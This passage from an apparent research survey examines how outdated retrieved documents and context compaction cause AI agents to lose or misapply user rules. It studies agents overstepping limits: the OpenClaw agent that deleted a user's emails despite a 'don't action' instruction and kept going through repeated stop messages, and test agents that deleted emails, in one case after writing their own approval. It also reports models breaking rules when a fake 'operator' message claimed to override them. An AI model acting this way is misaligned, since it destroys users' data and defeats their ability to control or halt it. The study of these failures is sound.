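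An update often changes a single number and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The sentences before and after the move are almost identical, while a paraphrase of the old sentence may share fewer of its words. In 98 labelled pairs, the average embedding similarity to the original was 0.812 for statements that contradicted it and 0.800 for statements that paraphrased it. A similarity cut-off would therefore be a poor way to decide whether new text repeats an old fact or replaces it. The sample is small and Yadav is promoting a product for this problem, but the result is unsurprising because embeddings are designed to measure how closely texts are related.

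Similarity search can also miss a contradiction. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts in police policies. The search easily found a conflict between two rules that set minimums of 20 and 16 hours, because each was the other's closest match. It missed the conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty and a rule that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. Their wording differs, so neither appeared among the other's 20 nearest neighbours. Neither retrieving more results nor using a reranking model helped. If a new policy uses new vocabulary, a search may return only the old one, and nothing in the model's context will show that the two disagree.

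Returning every version and letting the model choose is also risky. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, Özer and Yıldız (2025) asked older models questions such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014, and supplied Wikipedia pages that mention several teams. On questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without a page, its accuracy dropped to 83% with a page from around the right year and to 76% with the latest page. Retrieving only the relevant chunks kept accuracy at 90% to 92%.

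### Re-ranking by date and filtering by version

The simplest repair at the retrieval stage is to prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues took the four closest matches and re-ranked them by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Recency ranges from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest, and supersession is 1 if the text has explicit wording about one rule replacing another. The store held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, re-ranking reduced the rate at which outdated documents misled Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points.

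That still left rates of 53% to 61%, perhaps partly because of how the score measures recency. If a store covers forty years, a document four years newer than a competing one gains only 0.05, which a slight difference in wording can cancel. In an idealised trial with correct dates, a recency rule reduced GPT-4o's misled answers from 16 out of 66 to none.

Re-ranking depends on accurate dates. Without dates, it improved results by at most 4.0 points and in one case made them 1.1 points worse. When the researchers supplied wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any field, which was worse than ordinary search. Wrong dates are easy to produce. For example, a company that moves its wiki to a new server may well stamp every page with the date of the move.

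Even with accurate dates, the newest document may not be the one that applies. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, created 60 fictional company policies with four versions each and added recent chat messages that stated wrong values for some of them. For questions about current policy, the search ranked an outdated version first 35% of the time without giving weight to time, and 6.7% of the time with it. But the correct document came first for only 60% of these questions, up from 50%, so other wrong documents had replaced most of the outdated versions in first place. The data are synthetic and the search matched words instead of embeddings, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

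Answering some questions also requires the old version of a document. An order placed in February may fall under February's return policy, even if the shop has since changed it. In Xu's test, plain search ranked the right document first for only 1.7% of questions about a past date, while search that took the date into account did so for 71.7%. This is a reason to keep old versions, marked with the dates they were valid, instead of deleting them.

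Version-aware retrieval goes further than re-ranking by excluding documents from the wrong version. In the system that Huwiler and colleagues built, a language model extracts each document's title and version from its first pages. Software then links successive versions and records what changed between them. The model identifies each question's type and the version it concerns, and the search covers only that version. The system answered 90% of the 100 test questions correctly, compared with 58% for standard retrieval. On ten questions about changes that no changelog mentioned, it got six right, while the alternatives got at most one. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, the overall gap was narrower, at 55% against 47%.

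The method needs documents that give their version near the beginning. Huwiler and colleagues warn that it may fail when the version appears only in the file name, or when versions are identified by dates or code names, as they often are on internal pages. Many of their test questions also name the version they are about. A customer asking for a refund, or an engineer asking how to make a change, wants the rule that applies now, so the harness has to identify the current version before it can filter for it.

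Yadav's system stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as the service, its port and 8000. When a new value appears for the same subject and relation, the system records an end date for the old one and stops retrieving it. On four sets of changing software facts, a small model that had to answer gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% of the time with this system. But the test sentences followed fixed templates. In ordinary prose, software must first identify the subject, relation and value, which Yadav names as the main limitation.

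None of these remedies works unless someone has written down the new fact. Internal documentation often goes out of date because a system changes and nobody edits the page. The old page is then still the newest one available, so ranking by date puts it first. The only way to catch the error is to compare the page with the system it describes. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) covers 118 failures of AI coding agents that a developer recorded over six weeks. The largest group, 40.7%, was documentation that no longer matched the code. A single review by a language model missed about half of these mismatches. When the developer replayed one such case with a current model, the fault recurred in every unprotected run, but an automatic check that ran before each change was saved stopped it every time. The percentage may not be typical, because this is one person's project and most of the mismatches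 were found in a single day of auditing.

### The model's share of the blame

Under the conduct test, a model acts reasonably in following an undated page if it has never learned the current rule, but not in applying a page marked as expired. The small models in Ahmed and colleagues' test often ignored a stated end date.

The main experiment falls between these cases. The models could produce the right answer on their own, and a good adviser would at least mention that the document disagreed. Under neutral retrieval, a model that drops a correct answer is partly to blame. When the developer has told it to follow the document, much of the blame lies with that instruction, which is also part of the context. Training models to distrust documents in general would be a poor solution, because they would then benefit much less from current documents. Developers also need to notice the problem, which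 is difficult if they score answers by how closely they match the retrieved text, since an answer that matches an outdated page gets full marks.

Models do better when they can check a document against what it describes. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real software projects and had two models, one of them Claude Sonnet 5.5, fix 22 bugs. They ran each task with the line left as it was, corrected, or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs, but they soon found the new folder and fixed the bug in nearly every run. With the outdated line, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third.

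The agents did not always recover promptly. The old command ran no tests, but the way the agents shortened its output made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents usually recovered because the repository contradicted the instruction. An agent that applies an expired refund limit gets no such signal, because the order system will record either a refusal or a payment.

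No agent in any run corrected the instruction file, even when it had noticed that other parts of the file were out of date. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that each later session loads the same line and may run into the same problem again. The harness could reduce this by prompting agents to report any document that turns out to be wrong, but someone would still have to check the report and edit the page.

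## An instruction lost in a summary: the deleted emails of February 2026

Compaction can remove a rule that still applies. The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. On 23 February 2026, Yue wrote on X that an AI agent had quickly deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had close to 10 million views.

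The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Yue ran on a Mac mini and instructed by text message. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on what she called her toy inbox. It had worked there for weeks, according to a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

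Yue also posted a screenshot of the agent at work. One of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes by hand.

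Accounts of the damage differ widely. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 deleted emails, Windows Central "hundreds", and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* "thousands". Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The posts that Willison reproduces give no figure. The command in the screenshot excluded recent emails and the keep list, so it alone would not have emptied the inbox.

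The diagnosis that the summary lost the instruction is Yue's own. Her posts don't include the summary that replaced the conversation, so outsiders can't check whether the rule was missing from it. Before the incident, she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but she wrote that she might have missed something, which leaves room for another explanation. The agent later admitted violating her instruction, but Yue had just complained that it was deleting emails without her approval, so the admission is poor evidence of what its context contained when the deletions began.

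### The stop messages

The lost instruction does not explain why the agent ignored the stop messages. Yue sent them while the agent was already deleting emails, so the earlier compaction can't have removed them.

The harness may have delivered Yue's messages too late. According to *Steering queue*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, a message sent during a run waits by default for the current tool calls to finish, and in some modes for the whole run to end. Another command in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the February version handled messages the same way, a single looping command could have kept deleting emails while her messages waited.

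OpenClaw also had a built-in stop command, which Yue's messages apparently didn't match. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told her a plain "stop" was hard-coded into the software. In release notes shortly afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. This fault was separate from compaction. A working stop command would have let Yue limit the damage from her phone, whatever had started the deletions.

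### When a harness compacts the history

Most harnesses compact the history when it fills a set fraction of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the context window and α is the chosen fraction. UK AISI's Inspect software uses 0.9 by default, as does the agent software in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two options, one in which the developer sets a token threshold and one in which the developer's own program requests a summary when it wants one.

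According to its documentation from July 2026, OpenClaw instead reserves a fixed amount of space, at least 20,000 tokens by default. With a window of 200,000 tokens, it would compact the history once the context passed 180,000. It also compacts when a model provider rejects a request as too long, then retries the request. The version Yue used may have had different settings.

All these systems start compaction based on the amount of text, so an agent can work on a small inbox for weeks without triggering it. Yue's trial on the toy inbox fairly tested whether the agent understood the rule, but it probably didn't test whether the rule would survive compaction.

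The rule was also at risk because Yue gave it before the agent read the emails. OpenClaw keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word and summarises everything older, so with a large inbox the rule would soon have been in the part to be summarised. The July version prompts the agent to save important information to a file before compaction, but this helps only if the agent recognises the rule as worth saving.

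### An experiment modelled on the incident

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce such deletions. They filled an inbox with 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), mostly from the archive of the energy company Enron. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. It was instructed to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. Its tool for deleting emails did not require approval. Scripted user messages told the agent to keep going but never authorised a deletion.

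When the context passed 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b summarised it using OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. That prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, so the summariser had a place to record the rule. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with phrases such as "Continue" or "Go on", which made 100 sessions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. The rule survived compaction in 25 sessions and was lost in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These rates are less precise than they look because five sessions share each summary, so the 8% comes from only five summaries. The finding that the agent deleted nothing before compaction also comes from only 20 runs, not 100.

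In 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing. A summary that omits the rule can still describe the task as making suggestions, which gives the agent no reason to delete anything. But in one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. This was reasonable by the conduct test, because the agent's context now contained an instruction to delete and no instruction to wait.

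The researchers also ran a version of the repair test, starting again from the same summaries and inbox state but adding the rule to the first message after compaction. The agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions instead of 30, so the missing rule caused much of the problem but not all of it.

In those 13 sessions, the model broke a rule that was in its context. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. Under the conduct test, these failures are the model's, though a summary that described deletion as the task may have contributed. A newer model might well obey the restated rule more often. The same model wrote the summaries and acted on them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two roles.

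This evidence makes Yue's diagnosis more plausible but can't confirm it, because a leftover instruction to be proactive could have had the same effect.

### How often summaries lose a rule

To measure the loss more generally, Wang and colleagues built a larger test called CONPACT. It uses 15 standing rules, which the paper calls side constraints. One forbids the agent to open files in a confidential folder, and another requires a web search before every answer. The researchers inserted each rule into 150 histories: 50 chats, 50 records of agents using tools, and 50 research tasks. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. In the standard version, the rule came at the end of the user's first message and began "For the rest of this session".

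The test measures retention and compliance. Retention is the share of compacted histories that still contain the rule. GPT-5.4 judged whether each history did, and its verdicts matched a human reader's in all 50 cases checked. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model then follows the rule. The model reads the compacted history and a new request, such as "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late", and chooses between two responses, only one of which follows the rule.

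A model that has never seen the rule will still choose the right response about half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate

effective retention = (c_compacted − c_without) / (c_restated − c_without)

Here c_compacted is compliance after compaction, c_without is compliance when the full history never contained the rule, and c_restated is compliance when the rule is added after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means compliance was no higher than if the user had never given the rule. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-use histories with OpenClaw's prompt, the three figures were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, for a score of about 0.28.

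Retention averaged 17% across all methods and kinds of history. That average includes two methods in which no language model writes a summary. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other uses a small classifier to decide which words to keep. When the rule was in the user's first message, neither retained more than 0.4% of the rules for any kind of history. Summaries written by language models averaged 23%, with very large differences between them.

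| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Anthropic's prompt is a request for anything that would help continue the task, and it has no heading for constraints. GPT-5.4-mini did much better than the other models, although its histories were more than twice as long, at 220,000 tokens. With OpenClaw's prompt, it kept nearly every rule in the research tasks but almost none in the chats, so a developer who tested only on research tasks would have thought the problem was solved.

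The chats are partly artificial, because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser may lose a rule more easily among so many topics. The researchers also left out the largest commercial models because of cost, so the average of 17% is not an estimate for the best current agents.

Summarisers also lost most of the rules that people had written for their own purposes. Wang and colleagues collected 126 of these rules from GitHub issues, which are requests to fix or change software, along with records of coding agents working on those requests. The best summariser retained 28.6% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a rule as they worked. Compliance after compaction was still 80% to 86%, compared with 93% to 98% when the rule was restated. Many of these rules probably required something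 the model would have done anyway. Losing a rule does the most harm when the agent would otherwise tend to break it, as with Yue's.

A long history can also weaken a rule without compaction. gpt-oss-120b followed the inserted rules in only 59% to 71% of cases when the full history was still in the context, but in at least 93% when the rules came after a summary, immediately before the request. A larger context window would postpone compaction, but the model could still fail to follow a rule 100,000 tokens back.

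### Length, position and repetition

Summaries stay about the same length however much text they replace. When Wang and colleagues increased the history from 10,000 tokens to 100,000, the summaries grew by 28% at most, and some got shorter. A longer history therefore left less room for each rule. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the history grew.

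Compacting earlier may not help, because the agent must then compact more often. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, a rule at the start of a tool-use history survived compaction 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. If each compaction were an independent risk, a rule would survive two compactions at 50,000 tokens 35% of the time, no better than one at 100,000. A rule that survives one compaction may be more likely to survive the next, but the researchers measured only single compactions.

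The summariser was much more likely to keep rules that appeared later. In the same tool-use histories of 100,000 tokens, it kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the summarisation prompt, which comes after the history, so it is closest to the latest messages. In the 50,000-token histories, retention was 23 percentage points higher than in the longer ones for rules at the start, but only one point higher for rules at the end, as expected if this explanation is right. People tend to give rules at the start of a session, where the summariser is most likely to lose them.

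In the chats, repeating a rule up to ten times raised retention quickly, but retention levelled off at around 30 repetitions. Few users would repeat themselves that often. Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" also raised retention in the tool-use histories, from 24.4% to 38.3% with OpenClaw's prompt. Adding "For the rest of this session" as well brought no further gain.

### Storing rules apart from the summary

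Wang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding an instruction to Anthropic's summarising prompt to include every lasting constraint in the summary. In the chats, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. The summariser still had to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens.

Their better solution extracts the rules before any compaction. Each time the user sends a message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks it for standing rules. The model also receives the assistant's previous message, so it can interpret a phrase such as "do that going forward". The harness stores each rule as one sentence in a separate list and adds the whole list after the summary whenever it compacts the history. Later compactions can't erase the list, and the rules appear near the end of the context, where models follow them best.

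The list contained 90.3% of the inserted rules in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-use histories and 95.1% in the research tasks. Average compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Extraction is fast because the small model reads only the user's messages. It took no more than 13 seconds per history, even for the chats, which had about 257 user messages each.

The extractor was least reliable for rules about what an agent may do, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf, and losing these rules can do the most damage. It captured 88.2% of them on average and 82.7% in the chats. The scores measure only whether the inserted rule was in the list, so they don't show whether the extractor added rules that the user never intended.

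The extractor might have discarded Yue's instruction instead of keeping it as a standing rule. Its prompt covers only instructions that would clearly still apply after the user had moved on to an unrelated question, and it excludes instructions about the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to" was part of a request about one inbox. Wang and colleagues report results for the three sets of inserted rules, but not for the inbox experiment. A safer extractor would keep any limit on actions until the task it belongs to is finished.

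A rule can also stop applying. If Yue had approved the suggestions, a list that still contained "wait for approval" would have conflicted with her latest message. The extractor adds new rules and ignores duplicates, so a developer would need a way to remove a rule once the user has lifted it, without letting the agent decide whether the user has done so.

A stored rule is still only text for the model to read. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even with the rule restated in its context. An email tool that blocks deletions until the user approves them would be a stronger protection, because it works even when the rule is missing from the context or the model ignores it.

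## Summariser or agent: an experiment that exchanges the two

In the inbox experiment that Wang and colleagues modelled on Yue's deleted emails, one model both wrote the summaries and acted on them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separated the two jobs, first by editing summaries by hand and then by giving the jobs to different models.

Chen measures how much compaction alone increases violations. Suppose a company forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. If v is the probability that the agent breaks the rule, the increase is

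Δ = v(C(H), r) − v(H, r)

Here H is the history with the rule in it, C(H) is that history after compaction, and r is the forbidden request. Both terms use the same model and request, so any difference comes from compaction.

Each test session begins with a message that states a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that would normally lead the agent to break the rule. The request contains everything the agent needs, so a missing address or file can't explain a refusal. The agent must answer with a single tool call. A program, rather than a model, checks that call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company's domain.

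Five of the nine tasks use rules that an organisation might invent. They forbid emails to outsiders, emails in languages other than English, status reports by email, database work outside one cloud region, and purchases above $100. The other four cover actions that models often refuse because of their training: deleting production data, reading a private security key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs.

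Chen ran every task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. The table gives the share of runs with a violation in the three conditions most relevant here. Each model's figure is based on 27 runs.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
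| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The first column shows how often the models do these things when nobody has forbidden them. Compaction brought the rate about two-thirds of the way back to that level. In a larger repeat with five models, the increase was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

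DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rules. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. That may be right, but DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 runs after compaction and in 10 runs without ever being given it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Chen also gave the summariser a tight word limit. When Chen varied the limit, violations rose from 7% with 300-word summaries to 28% with 15-word summaries, which have hardly any room for a rule. Real summaries are usually longer, but they also replace much longer histories, so the 30% is a poor guide to how often any particular product loses a rule.

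### Removing the rule and restoring it

Compaction shortens the context, rewords the task and may drop the rule, and any of these changes could affect the agent. Chen used GLM-5.1 to test these changes separately. With a full history of 5,900 tokens, GLM never broke a rule, so a history of that length was not enough to cause the failure. When Chen gave GLM a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to 0%.

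This is an unusually clean version of the repair test, because the two summaries differ only in the rule. GLM was also a good choice of model because it had no violations after compaction in the main experiment, so the 60% can't reflect a general tendency to break rules.

The check on length is weaker because 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's history, and in CONPACT much longer histories weakened rules without compaction.

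### Exchanging the two models

In the main experiment, each model acted on summaries it had written itself. Chen then took three of the models and tried every pairing of summariser and agent on the five organisation-specific rules. Each cell in the table covers only 15 runs.

| Summariser | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
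| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs with its own summaries and in 8 of 15 with DeepSeek's. Its clean record in the main experiment therefore came from how it summarises, not from acting more cautiously. DeepSeek's violations fell from 14 with its own summaries to 2 with GLM's.

Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. Averaged over the three summarisers, it was 56% with DeepSeek as the agent, 38% with GLM and 29% with Claude. Changing the summariser therefore changed the average rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent changed it by up to 27.

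Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent, which is slightly too strong. When both agents were given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 14 times and Claude 5 times, a gap too large to be due to chance. This doesn't make DeepSeek the worse agent, because if the summary omits the rule, emailing a contract to a lawyer is an ordinary request, and an agent that sends it passes the conduct test. Claude may just have been more hesitant about ordinary requests.

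### The summariser is a model too

A reader could fairly object that blaming the summariser still means blaming the model when one model does both jobs. As the agent, Claude never broke a rule that was in its context, but its summaries led to violations in about half of the runs in the exchange.

The software around the summariser is part of the explanation. The harness developer writes the summariser's prompt, sets its word limit and decides what it reads. GLM kept most rules in Chen's own harness. When Chen ran the same model with LangMem, a widely available memory library with its own summarising component, violations reached 70% in 20 runs.

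Models also differ in how well their summaries preserve constraints. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave several coding agents the same harness and a summarising prompt that explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules, which forbade copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

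The same prompt produced such different summaries that the models must be partly the cause. The comparison is imperfect because each model summarised its own work, and some agents had already broken a rule by then. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may be less likely to restate the rule against it. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b lost most of the rules even when it summarised research histories that the same model had written, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the losses.

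Many products use different models for the summariser and the agent. Microsoft's *Compaction*, a guide to its agent software, recommends a smaller, cheaper model for writing summaries. A company could therefore choose its agent model carefully but run it on summaries from a model nobody had examined.

Salle and colleagues replaced the larger models' summariser with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On tasks that involved reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear change. These scores measure the quality of the work, not obedience to rules, but they suggest that a summariser that suits one agent may not suit another.

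The same division of fault appears when agents report to one another. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested simulated bank agents that check customers' identities. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent decided using only written reports from its helpers. With the open model Qwen2.5-32B, 22 of the 26 decisive facts that the helpers found never reached the coordinator, compared with 1 of 18 with gpt-4.1-mini. When a single agent did all the work, neither model could lose a fact this way.

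In one of these cases, a customer shares a name with a politician, but the date of birth and nationality differ. If the report omits the difference, the coordinator treats an innocent customer as a risk. Li and Wang write that "the component that violates is not the component that failed". Their agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the experiment is better evidence of how facts get lost than of how well such systems work overall.

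The objection therefore changes who should act on Chen's result, but not where the failure begins. An engineer should fix the step that writes the summary by changing its model, prompt or word limit. Replacing only the agent would usually help much less.

### Rules that exist only in the context

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the organisation-specific rules and by 6 points for the norms that models learn in training. The largest increases were for the English-only rule (67 points) and the ban on outside emails (62). Disclosing a social security number and disabling audit logs did not become more common.

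Both the rule in its context and its training give a model reason to protect a social security number, so if the summary drops the rule, the training remains. A model doesn't learn from training that a company caps purchases at $100, so once that rule is gone, the agent has no reason to refuse a larger one. The increase for trained norms is small because losing those rules matters less, not because summaries preserve them better. The overall figure of 30% depends on Chen's mix of five tasks of one kind and four of the other. For a shop whose refund limits are specific to it, the 50-point figure is more relevant.

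Summaries seem to drop some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. Compaction lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those that put something off limits. The researchers think this is because an agent can recover what it is building from its files, whereas a limit may exist only in the conversation. A second model judging the same summaries found more losses overall but a similar pattern.

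The type of message that contains the rule also matters. Chen placed the same organisation-specific rules in four types of message and tested three models.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

The system message did well because the harness never compacts it. Microsoft's software also keeps all system messages when it summarises or removes other older messages. The zero therefore comes from the harness, so a developer can't use it to judge how well the summariser writes.

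Harnesses differ in which messages they keep when they write a summary. UK AISI's Inspect software keeps the input messages as well as the system messages, so a rule in the opening request should survive. In the harness that Salle and colleagues used, the summary replaces that request. A rule that holds in a test with one harness could therefore be lost in a product built on another.

Claude Code protects only some rule files from compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, rule files in subfolders, and rules tied to particular files, enter the message history when the agent works on the files concerned. Compaction then summarises them with the rest of the history, so a team could lose a rule because of the folder it was in. Anthropic advises developers to put any rule that must persist in the file at the top of the project.

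Moving every rule into the system message would solve the problem only for people who control that message. A user who gives instructions halfway through a session doesn't control it, and neither does an agent that finds a company policy through a search.

### Rules that survive in the wrong form

Compaction can also damage a rule without removing it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a software maintenance agent that must not delete release files unless a certain check succeeds. This rule can fail to govern the agent's decision in three ways.

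The summary may omit the rule, so the agent sees the request to clean up but no limit on it. It may weaken the rule, for example to "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids. Or it may keep the wording but attach the rule to the wrong thing. If the rule refers to "this repo" and the summary covers work on two repositories, the rule can end up protecting the wrong one. Santos-Grueiro treats a rule that becomes stricter, such as "never delete release files", as a loss of usefulness, not of safety.

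An engineer who searches summaries for key words would notice an absent rule but could easily miss a weakened or misattached one. To catch those, the engineer has to compare what the original and the summary each allow and which objects each applies to. Santos-Grueiro has much less evidence for misattached rules than for absent and weakened ones.

Losing a rule doesn't always lead to harm. In Santos-Grueiro's test of behaviour, five models produced 90 responses. The rule was missing or damaged in 20 of them, but none of the 90 proposed a forbidden action. The final requests were neutral, such as asking the agent to resolve a ticket, and the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy. Another 21 responses were malformed, so they are weak evidence about safety.

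Chen's sessions, by contrast, always end with a request for what the rule forbids, so the 30% is the chance of a violation once someone makes that request, not the chance of one in any session with compaction. Many sessions never include such a request. Salle and colleagues followed up 48 dropped instructions in real sessions, and half never became relevant again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 instructions that the summary had kept, but that difference could be due to chance.

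A summary can also add information that wasn't in the original. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The paper argues that an agent can't tell which entries record facts and which the summariser inferred. For example, a summary in the inbox experiment changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

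### Pinning rules in place

Repeated compaction, which CONPACT did not cover, makes the loss worse, because each new summary draws on the previous one and cannot recover a rule that is already missing. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues found that, of three rules, an average of 0.92 were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

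Chen's remedy is to pin the rules. The harness adds them back after every compaction, as with Wang and colleagues' separate list. It copies them word for word and checks that the new context still contains them. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, a tiny part of most agents' contexts.

Pinning the rule could make agents refuse too much, so Chen also tested permitted versions of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the limit. Three models completed 99% of these with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an uncompacted history. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was among 15 others.

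Chen acknowledges that the method misses expectations that nobody stated, because the harness can pin only rules it can quote.

Changes to a rule are harder to handle. When a recent message claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules, the models broke those rules in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as closed to changes from the conversation only reduced this to 10%. Chen argues that this happens because a model cannot reliably tell a genuine update from a false one when both reach it as text. Real changes should therefore come through a separate channel, such as a settings page that only the operator can edit. The shop would need this even if nobody tried to deceive its agent, because a stray notice about last year's returns policy could also look like an update.

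Pinned rules can also outgrow the space set aside for them. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases with limited room for rules, and in 25 of them simple pinning left out some of the rules and called the model anyway. When the software first checked whether all the rules would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. Stopping is safer, but the agent then does no work until someone shortens the rules or makes more room for them.

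A pinned rule works only if the agent follows it, and the agent in the inbox experiment did not always do so. Chen's 0% comes from sessions that end with one tool call soon after compaction, so it probably overstates how well pinning would protect an agent that works for hours between compactions.

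## Missing images: models that describe pictures they never received

A missing photograph should be easier to notice than a rule missing from a summary, which can still look complete without it. Suppose a patient photographs a mole and asks a medical AI assistant whether it looks dangerous. The upload fails without an error message, and the harness sends only the question. The model's context mentions "this mole" but contains no image, so a careful reader would reply that no picture had arrived.

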